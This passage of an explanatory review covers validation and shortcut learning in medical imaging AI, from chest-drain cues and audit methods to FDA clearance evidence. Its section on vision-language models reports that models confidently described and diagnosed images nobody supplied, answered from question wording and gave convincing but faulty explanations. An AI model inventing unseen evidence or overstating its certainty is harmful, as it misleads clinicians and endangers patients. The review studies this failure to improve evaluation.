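The older position is that external validation is a minimum requirement. Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, say it is essential to test a model on data not used in its development before considering whether to use the model. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* adds that the new patients must be representative of those for whom doctors will use the model. The covid-19 model in the table supports this position. Without external data, its developers would have had an AUC of 0.99 and no measurement showing that it could fall to 0.64.

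In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) object to making broad generalisability the goal because this can mean overlooking situations in which a model would be clinically useful. They argue that developers should aim for systems that help at the bedside. They describe a doctor wondering whether conclusions from covid-19 patients in China and Italy several months earlier still apply in his own intensive care unit, where treatment has changed. In their view, a model that helps patients in that unit could be worth using even if it failed elsewhere.

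Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model can never be finally "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and both change over time. One of their examples is a model for predicting covid-19 deaths, tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its performance varied between groups, which a single external test could not have shown. The average AUC was 0.77, but the range expected for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with an expected range of 0.23 to 1.89, so at a new hospital the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

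They still want more external validation studies, covering many places, and recommend a local test before a hospital starts using a model. But they question journals that require every new model to come with one external validation, because developers can then report whichever hospital gave a favourable result. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* raises the related concern that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use.

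Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, proposing that each hospital test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. The hospital would first run the model on old records. It would then run the model in silent mode, recording predictions for current patients without showing them to staff, and use the results to adjust the model.

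Youssef and colleagues' argument is strongest for models that use process-of-care variables. If a model predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how, since patients, care and record-keeping differ so much. They cite Epic's decision to adapt its sepsis model to each hospital as a step in this direction. A local test can also measure whether alerts disrupt work or change treatment, which can't be measured using archived data from another hospital.

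Some evidence supports training models locally as well as testing them locally. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of intensive care predictions, found that simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere. Some of that advantage could come from local habits that predict outcomes but are not evidence of disease.

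### What a local test can miss

An internal test set, drawn from the same hospital as the training data, can contain the same shortcuts. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) notes that the two datasets can share scanning protocols, reporting practices and patient selection.

Whether this applies depends on where the model was trained. A hospital's local test is an internal validation if the model was trained on that hospital's own patients. If the model was trained entirely elsewhere, the local test is also an external validation, and a shortcut specific to the developer's hospital may well fail. Under the proposal by Youssef and colleagues, local testing starts as external validation and becomes internal, because adjusting the model during silent mode lets it learn features specific to the local scanner, which will raise its scores in later tests at that hospital.

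Repeating the test helps when something changes. For example, it should reveal if a model that relied on an old scanner suddenly gets worse after the hospital replaces it. Silent mode would also reveal if a model depends on billing codes entered after discharge. But the invented drain detector would have an AUC of 0.875 every year as long as the hospital used drains in the same way.

Local tests are also limited by sample size. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group, usually those with the disease. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, a hospital needs X-rays from at least 5,000 patients to reach 100 cases. If 80% of those cases have drains, only 20 are untreated. A detector that found 15 of the 20 would have a sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. Five hospitals that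 labelled drains the same way could pool 100 untreated cases and narrow that interval to roughly 65% to 83%.

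## Tests and remedies for shortcuts, from 2021

Researchers could test a pneumothorax detector on patients without chest drains only because someone had noticed the drains. Developers also need ways to find cues that nobody suspects and to stop models from relying on them. Researchers have proposed many methods of both kinds, but they often test them on artificial shortcuts they added to the images.

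### Saliency maps

Many researchers start with a saliency map. Grad-CAM, a common method, weights the features in one of a network's last layers by how strongly each affects the score. For an image 224 pixels wide, these features may form a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, so the heat map is blurry and a thin chest drain fills only part of each cell it crosses.

In 2021 Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays with pneumonia or pneumothorax. They checked whether the maps showed where the disease was, changed when random numbers replaced the network's trained weights, and stayed similar after retraining. Every method failed at least one check, and all eight located disease less accurately than networks trained to locate it. In 2022 Saporta and colleagues compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven were less accurate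 than a radiologist, especially for small findings and those with complicated shapes.

These results make it hard to draw conclusions from a single map. If the map highlights an area outside the lungs, the model may be using a shortcut or the map may be wrong. If it highlights the collapsed lung, the model may still be relying on a drain, which often lies across the same part of the chest.

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models that demonstrably relied on an artificial cue, then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal it to a user who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, particularly when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Saliency methods also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

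DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who showed that the covid-19 detectors relied on markers and shoulder position, argued that developers should be required to use explanation methods before a model reaches patients. Their study supports a limited version of this, because the maps pointed to cues that the researchers could then test by editing images. But the maps could not have shown that a model was free of shortcuts, and they would have been less helpful with a cue the researchers could not see.

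### Comparing maps from three networks

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tried to make saliency maps less dependent on the viewer's judgement. Their method, OSCAR, compares the disease model under test with a network trained to detect the same disease on data balanced for a suspected attribute, such as sex, and with another trained to predict the attribute itself.

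The software divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each network, and takes each region's median rank across all test images. Suppose the shoulders rank 20th for the balanced disease model, first for the network that predicts sex, and third for the model under test. If other regions show the same pattern, the model under test probably uses some of the same information as the sex network.

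Achara and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs and on brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, with sex as the suspected shortcut in both. They report that the correlations between rankings reflected how strongly sex and disease were linked in the training data. Weakening the influence of the suspicious regions also reduced performance differences between groups.

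The evidence is still indirect, because two networks can use different features in the same region. For example, fluid collects at the bottom of the lungs, where breast tissue also casts a shadow. OSCAR also requires a record of each patient's sex and enough data to train the balanced model, and a developer who has both could consider using the balanced model instead.

### Auditing the data with G-AUDIT

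Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a disease model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It gives each recorded attribute, such as age or hospital, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. For example, a model can't use the hospital as a shortcut if disease is equally common at every hospital, or if the images contain no trace, such as a logo, of where they were taken.

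The audit works as follows:

1. For each attribute A, calculate how much it reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

   utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half of all patients are sick, H(Y) is 1 bit. If two hospitals each supply half of the patients, and 75% are sick at one and 25% at the other, knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty to 0.81 bits, so the utility is 0.19.
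2. Train networks to predict the attribute from the input, using cross-validation so that no patient's prediction comes from a network trained on that patient.
3. Use the same formula to calculate detectability, which is how much the predictions reveal about the true attribute.
4. Ask a medical expert whether the attributes that score high on both measures are real evidence or possible shortcuts.

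Step 2 must change when the disease affects the image. If most men in a dataset have a tumour and most women do not, a network could guess a patient's sex by detecting the tumour. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks for sick and healthy patients. They don't do this when the label results from what the inputs describe, such as death in intensive care, because separating patients by outcome can create false links. Among patients who died, for example, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in general.

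The researchers applied G-AUDIT to the 25,331 training images of the 2019 ISIC skin collection, leaving out images with missing information. The label was whether the lesion was malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
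| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Networks could recover the original height and width even after the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three highest-ranked attributes.

In the two-hospital example, a utility of only 0.05 would require a split of about 63% to 37%, which is close to the imbalance that measurably biased networks in the photoacoustic study. The comparison is approximate because G-AUDIT also adjusts its scores for chance and the number of categories.

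To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how strongly it was linked to malignancy. They trained a model at each strength and tested it on images with the link completely reversed. When the mark was linked to malignancy as strongly as the top skin attributes were, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case for one attribute, since real cues are harder to detect than the mark and a new clinic is unlikely to reverse the link completely.

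The text data consisted of 5,201 short passages from clinical notes, and the task was to recognize language that stigmatizes patients. For two of the three kinds of language studied, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. This result does not rule out unequal performance between groups, because the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black.

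The third dataset held the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, labeled by whether they died. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature was easy to detect because the database stored it as a negative number. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. These describe the care a patient received, but they also indicate severe illness, so the scores alone are not enough to decide whether a model should use them.

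### Attributes nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes. The 2025 skin audit did not score rulers, ink or patches, so it provides no evidence about them. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their method would have found chest drains and X-ray watermarks automatically, without the manual inspection that exposed them. That is true only if someone had first labelled them, which is often the hard part. The approach seems sensitive where labels exist. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for images, reports that it reliably identified nearly imperceptible artifacts.

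*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that predicts missing attributes, such as age, camera or image quality, from each image. It then corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of patients whose attributes are known. Developers can compare errors across the predicted groups, or use the groups in a training method that improves results for the group where the model performs worst.

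The researchers added CAPRA to five such training methods on retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, fell in four. The exception was one method on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. The largest gains came with a method that did very poorly without CAPRA and that Li and colleagues say is less suited to missing information. CAPRA reduces labelling, but developers still have to decide which attributes to look for.

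### Better data and balanced data

The best remedy is to select patients and images so that the cue is no longer linked to the disease. For pneumothorax, developers could collect the X-ray taken before the drain went in. Drawing sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals, scanners and months also balances many unrecorded cues. Careful selection takes time and may leave a smaller dataset, but Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, cite evidence that it can still improve performance on new data. Simply merging data from more hospitals can make the problem worse.

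Developers can rebalance an existing dataset by repeating examples of rare combinations. Suppose 1,000 training images include 475 men with fluid around the lungs, 475 women without it, 25 men without it and 25 women with it. Including each of the last 50 images 19 times makes all four groups equal, so sex no longer predicts fluid. But the network still learns from only 25 different women with fluid, and the repetition gives more weight to any other cue those images happen to share. Repetition also cannot balance a dataset that has no women with fluid.

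Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with disentanglement, a change to the training that divides a network's internal features into two parts, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the shortcut. A penalty discourages the two parts from containing the same information. They tried several versions of the penalty, including distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are independent, and an estimate of mutual information made by a second network. They also tested the adversarial method described earlier for pathology slides.

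The medical tests used CheXpert X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan of the layers of the retina. In the CheXpert task, the model had to detect fluid, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In the OCT task, it had to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial image filter. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. The table gives the AUC on a test set with no link between shortcut and label and on sets where the link was reversed, along with the training time on CheXpert.

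| Training method | CheXpert, no link | CheXpert, reversed | OCT, reversed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best methods and took the least time. Disentanglement was more useful on the retinal scans, although rebalancing's results there varied considerably between runs. A developer should therefore try rebalancing first, but expect a more complex method to beat it.

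Networks with similar AUCs had very different features. On CheXpert, a simple classifier could identify sex from the disease features with 67% accuracy after rebalancing, but only 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, where 50% is chance. The reversed AUCs were 0.84 and 0.85, respectively. Removing most of the remaining information about sex therefore made almost no difference to diagnostic performance, another sign that a model does not necessarily rely on all the information that can be decoded from its features.

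The benefit also depended on how strongly the shortcut was linked to the label. On the retinal scans, the methods clearly beat ordinary training only when at least 90% of the filtered images showed drusen. On CheXpert, several methods already helped when 70% to 85% of the men had fluid. Each test concerned a single known shortcut, and Müller and Berens share the knee X-ray researchers' concern that a network may switch to another.

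### Learning from a small clean dataset

All the remedies in that comparison require a shortcut label for every training image. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) instead used a small set of images without the shortcut. They trained a teacher network on this clean set and a student network on the larger set that contained the shortcut. They penalized the student for wrong answers and for differing from the teacher, both in its final prediction and in predictions made from its intermediate layers.

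The intermediate layers matter because different shortcuts affect different depths of a network. When the researchers added faint noise to every image of a diseased patient, the network became overconfident in its earliest layers. A small square in the image mainly affected later layers. Matching only the teacher's final predictions worked much less well. With the noise, the student's AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.69 when it also matched intermediate layers.

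One experiment used 2,914 CheXpert images, half with pneumothorax and half with no finding. The teacher received 20% of them. In the student's images, the artificial shortcut always matched the diagnosis. The table shows AUCs on MIMIC-CXR images, which come from Boston and have no artificial shortcut.

| Training | Noise | Square, fixed position | Square, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on clean images | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
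| Ordinary, with the shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| CutMix | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Student with a teacher | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

CutMix replaces part of each training image with a patch from another. It needs no shortcut labels and worked fairly well against the squares, but a patch cannot remove noise that covers the whole image.

Boland and colleagues also tested two methods that focus training on poorly predicted patients, this time with a slightly weaker link (95%). GroupDRO uses shortcut labels to improve results in the worst group. Just Train Twice does not need these labels. It trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the patients the first got wrong. When the shortcut was a fixed square, the gap in sensitivity between patients who fitted the shortcut and patients who contradicted it was 98 percentage points with GroupDRO, 95 with Just Train Twice and 9 with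 the student. When the shortcut was noise, the student's gap was still 37 points. The researchers used the recommended settings for GroupDRO and Just Train Twice without tuning them to these data, which may exaggerate the student's advantage.

The main difficulty is finding the clean images. A teacher trained on 5% of the skin data, or 56 images, reduced the bias substantially, but larger clean sets worked better. The researchers knew which images were clean because they had added the shortcuts themselves. The chest X-rays without added shortcuts still came from CheXpert, where many patients with pneumothorax have real drains, so the teacher could have learned to rely on drains and passed this on to the student. Developers should also test the teacher alone, because if it does as well as the student, training on the larger dataset hasn't helped.

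The remedies require different information about the shortcut:

| Remedy | Information developers need |
|---|---|
| Rebalancing, adversarial training, disentanglement, GroupDRO | A shortcut label for every training image |
| CAPRA | Labels for a small set of patients |
| Distillation from a teacher | A small set of images without the shortcut |
| Just Train Twice, CutMix | No shortcut labels for training |
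| Prevalence calibration | Labels for a separate set of patients and for each new patient |

Even methods that need no labels for training need some for testing, so that developers can measure whether the model performs any better on patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### An order of tests for one model

Developers can begin with inexpensive checks of the data and leave retraining until they know which cues matter. For a single model, a reasonable order is:

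1. Have a clinician read a random sample of cases for each label, note any suspicious cues, and confirm that every input will exist when the model makes its prediction. This can expose wrong labels and label leakage.
2. Count how often each cue accompanies the disease, and test whether a network can recover it from the input. High scores on both establish that the shortcut is available, but not that the model uses it.
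3. Measure how well the cues predict the label without the image. If they do as well as the model, its AUC is no evidence that it has learned to recognize the disease.
4. Calculate the model's AUC among patients without the cue, then on a matched test set. A large drop suggests that the overall score depended on the cue or on something that accompanies it. Check the labels and the difficulty of the cases before blaming the cue.
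5. Change only the cue, by taking a second picture or editing the first, and compare the effect with that of random edits. This can establish reliance directly, but only for that cue in those images.
6. Review saliency maps and missed cases for cues that nobody listed, and repeat steps 4 and 5 for each one. The maps can suggest a shortcut but cannot rule one out.
7. If the training data are available, retrain the model with the link between cue and disease weakened, or use the shortcut test of Brown and colleagues. This can show whether reliance on the cue causes the errors, and whether a remedy improves on simple rebalancing.
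8. Test the final model at hospitals that supplied no training data, and report the same patient groups separately. This can expose cues specific to the original hospital, even unrecorded ones. A cue that nobody has noticed, and that accompanies the disease everywhere, can still pass every test on this list.

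## Models that read both images and text, from 2024

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. General chatbots such as GPT-5 can do this, and some developers train versions for medicine, such as Microsoft's LLaVA-Med (2024) and Google DeepMind's MedGemma (2025). These models can take a shortcut that an ordinary X-ray classifier cannot, because the question itself may reveal the answer.

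A question that asks which type of fracture an X-ray shows reveals that there is a fracture. The answer options can also hint at the answer, for instance if the correct one is usually the most detailed. Sometimes ordinary medical knowledge is enough to guess the answer without the X-ray. If the question describes a tall young man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, a pneumothorax is a good guess.

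A model can rely on the question without using the image, but it needs the image to find a hospital marker or a chest drain, which MedCLIP may rely on. If the right answer to 80 of 100 questions about pneumothorax is "yes", a model that always answers "yes" is right 80 times, with or without the images. A model that relies on drains would do worse without the images, so testing it without them would make it appear to be using the lungs. Editing the drains out of the images would expose this shortcut, but would not affect the model that always answers "yes".

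### Why a model might ignore the image

Developers usually start with a language model that has learned a great deal about medicine from text, then train it on images paired with questions and answers. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University preprint, suggests that the model may learn to answer from its existing knowledge, because training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reaches them.

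*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes a more detailed explanation. The language part of the model starts out so accurate that few errors remain for training to correct, so the part that processes images receives only a weak signal. The training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so training never teaches the model to point out the problem. The model may answer as if it had seen the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. Image collections favour noteworthy cases, so that image is likely to show disease. This is a hypothesis, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the internal mechanism either.

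A model's answer to a question about an image does not show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the image. Matching responses are only indirect evidence that the model ignored the image, because a model can read an image correctly and also guess correctly without it.

### Descriptions of images that did not exist

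Asadi and colleagues call an answer a "mirage" if it describes an image nobody supplied and expresses no doubt about it. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to license plates, and sent them to the models without any images. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their* reports that there were 12 models. They included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

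On average, the models described the absent images more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that did not exist, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a missing brain scan. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

These rates are approximate. GPT-5 classified the answers, and an answer counted as a mirage unless GPT-5 flagged it as uncertain or as mentioning a missing image, so even answers that described no image could count. The models also reported missing images more often in their chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces the researchers used. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" made mirages about as common in the chat interfaces as in the programming interfaces.

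In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal", but it named a disease in more than half of its answers, including heart attacks and melanoma. The researchers falsely told the model that the prompt had an attachment, so the experiment best represents software that tells the model to expect an image but fails to send it. The experiment did not measure how often this happens in hospitals.

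### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues tested four models with and without images on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Three of the benchmarks were medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them, and this share tended to be highest on the medical benchmarks.

The table gives results for three of the models on two medical benchmarks. MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 questions about clinical images. The percentages without images are calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly. The last column covers only the questions that all three models got wrong without images.

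| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |

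Both benchmarks offer up to five answer options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. All three models did clearly better than that without images. The paper claims that accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them in every case, but its own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 percentage points with them. The counts may come from a separate run.

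Dividing accuracy without images by accuracy with them also exaggerates the problem because it ignores lucky guesses. The third medical benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% with the images and 50% by guessing at random without them would still appear to keep 62.5% of its accuracy.

The researchers recommend comparing models only on questions that none of them can answer without the image. This removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA and 74% of those in MedXpertQA-MM. But if three models guessed independently at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The method therefore also discards many questions that require the image. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the models did about as well as chance, perhaps partly because those questions are unusually hard. On MedXpertQA-MM they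 did much better than chance, which suggests that they used the images for some questions.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. This shows that the wording and answer options contain enough clues for a top score, and that testing on held-out questions from the same benchmark does not reveal the problem. It does not show that the model has more radiology knowledge, because the model was trained on questions written in the same way.

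Benchmark designers often look for such clues by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this instruction with leaving out the image without telling the model, but only in GPT-5.1, which generally did worse with the instruction. They conclude that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present. The instruction may also have made the model more cautious. Either way, this method can underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

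### Changing the question

Removing the image is one of several ways to test how a model reaches its answer. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) is apparently an early version of *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, which Nature Medicine published in June 2026. The study made several changes to benchmark questions, each of which should affect a reliable model differently.

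| Change | Expected response | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | The model asks for it or does much worse | Accuracy barely falls |
| Reorder the answer options | The diagnosis stays the same | The diagnosis changes |
| Replace the wrong options | The diagnosis stays the same | The model switches to a wrong option |
| Replace the image with one showing another listed disease | The diagnosis changes to match | The model keeps the original diagnosis |

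The preprint reports that leading models could often guess the right answer with key information missing, but that very small changes to a prompt could confuse them. The models also gave convincing explanations with faulty reasoning. With clinicians' help, the researchers found that popular medical benchmarks differ widely in what they measure.

A detailed case history may be enough to identify the disease, and a correct answer without the image then shows a fault in the benchmark rather than the model. New wrong options can make a question easier or harder for doctors too. Replacing the image is the most direct test of whether a model uses it, because the text stays the same while the right answer changes. However, a model could still pass by recognizing a chest drain in the new image rather than the disease itself.

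### Models that always answer no

Some models give nearly the same answer whatever the image shows. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 6,048 questions about ChestX-ray14 images, where random guessing would get half right. One model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to 98.6% of them. Two others, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax. In one of these cases, HuatuoGPT's answer described the lungs as well expanded, with no air outside them.

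Wrong labels cannot explain why two models missed all 432 cases. In that example, MedGemma and another model, Lingshu, identified the pneumothorax that HuatuoGPT missed. A model that detected most of the 432 cases might still be relying on chest drains.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) measured how often the image affected models' answers in 452 cases. For some systems, the image never affected the answers on any finding, while other systems did use it.

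### Heat maps and average anatomy

Vision-language models assign attention weights to parts of an image, and developers often display these weights as a heat map. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared such maps with radiologists' markings. According to the Russian news article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (iXBT), they tested MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 on three public datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax.

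They also compared the maps with simple templates based on the average location of each finding, because a map can match a radiologist's marking without depending on the patient's X-ray. If a finding is at the bottom of the lung in 90 of 100 patients, a template that always highlights that area is right 90 times. A model that is also right 90 times may have learned only the usual location, and its maps for the other ten patients can show whether it learned more.

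MAIRA-2's maps matched the radiologists' markings best, followed by MedGemma's and then the two LLaVA models'. But in typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates. Only MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did better than the templates in atypical cases, where the finding was far from its average location. This is good evidence that their maps respond to the individual image, but it does not show that their answers depend on the highlighted areas.

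Radiologists also rated maps for 124 cases, and their ratings differed from the automatic scores. A broader map that made clinical sense sometimes convinced them more than one that closely matched the marked area. A map that looks plausible to a doctor may therefore still be inaccurate.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether attention maps show which parts of an image affect a model's answers. The researchers hid small patches of chest X-rays and recorded which ones changed the model's prediction. In three versions of MedGemma-4B and in Qwen3-VL, areas with more attention tended to affect the prediction slightly less, with correlations from −0.05 to −0.17. These models did use the image, but their attention maps were a poor guide to which parts they used. For LLaVA-RAD the correlation was positive, but its answers were the same without the image 99.1% of the time, so its map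 explained almost nothing. Hiding patches can also miss the effect of a finding that extends over several of them, because the finding may remain visible when one is hidden.

### Newer models and clinical use

The published accuracies and mirage rates describe older models and are not estimates for the models on sale at the end of 2026. The models in the *Illusion of Readiness* preprint were at least nine months old when the journal version appeared in June 2026. Companies have also replaced the models that Asadi and colleagues tested in their March preprint.

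Despite this objection, if a text-only model can get the top score on ReXVQA, a newer model's high score there is not evidence that it reads X-rays well. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, from October 2026, found that for 46.1% of questions across ten domains, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Lucky guesses by any of the five would raise that figure. Adding the image improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points in one domain but by 77.3 in another, so some sets of questions depend heavily on the image.

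The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test that compared 16 newer models with radiologists on 200 cases. Confident correct answers earned points, confident wrong answers lost points, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists. The scores do not show how much a model relied on the image and how much on the accompanying text. Measuring that would require repeating the test without the images or with another patient's images.

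Hospitals could prevent one kind of mirage with software that sends a question only after the image has arrived. This would not help if the model received the image but did not use it. Asadi and colleagues suggest routinely comparing the model's answers with and without the image. They report that a related safeguard eliminated mirages in a system for heart images without reducing its diagnostic accuracy.

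None of these studies measured whether patients do better or worse when doctors use the models. Asadi told Live Science that the models are very good at interpreting images, but a model can be good at this and still invent images when none is present. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that developers should use benchmarks to choose which models to test, but not to justify using a model on patients. It notes that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have helped patients.

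## Approval and hospital use, to December 2026

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the FDA before it can sell a model that reads medical images. Most companies use the 510(k) process, in which they must show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 668 went through the 510(k) process, 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

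Comparing a new product with an older one can fail to reveal a shortcut. If a detector already on the market relies on chest drains, a new one that also relies on them could match its accuracy on similar X-rays, and both would miss the same untreated patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that a new product can depend on a chain of older ones, many of which never had rigorous clinical testing.

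### The evidence behind cleared devices

*Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their 2021 study of the 130 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2015 to 2020. The study relied on the FDA's published summary of each device. Companies had tested only four devices prospectively, meaning on data collected while the device was in use, and none of the four was among the 54 high-risk devices. Thirty-seven summaries reported tests at more than one site, four reported a single site and 89 did not give the number of sites. Only 17 mentioned results for demographic subgroups.

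FDA reviewers see more than the public does, so missing figures do not prove that nobody ran the tests. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device may have little information beyond what is public.

Wu and colleagues also trained three pneumothorax detectors, each at a different American hospital, and tested each one on patients from the other two. Accuracy fell substantially at the other hospitals. Among patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the difference in AUC between White and Black patients was 0.024 with the detector trained there, and 0.043 and 0.109 with the other two. The researchers attribute the variation between hospitals to differences in patient demographics. Differences in labels, equipment and the detectors' reliance on chest drains could also have contributed, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

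Reporting was not much better in later counts. In the study of 691 devices, only 127 summaries gave the test locations, with a median of four locations. Only 31 described the patients' demographics, and 60 reported any assessment of bias, usually by sex or age.

The newest count, by Abulibdeh and colleagues, covers 1,357 devices authorized by December 5, 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered trials, and three to trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. In radiology, they found trials for three of 1,059 devices. Nine of the 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis.

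These figures are approximate. The researchers found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that began after a device was cleared. They describe all 34 trials as prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective.

Recalls are also a poor way to detect shortcuts. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices cleared by August 2024, on average 1.2 years after approval. A detector that misses untreated patients might never prompt a recall, because each miss looks like an ordinary mistake.

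### What the FDA asks developers to show

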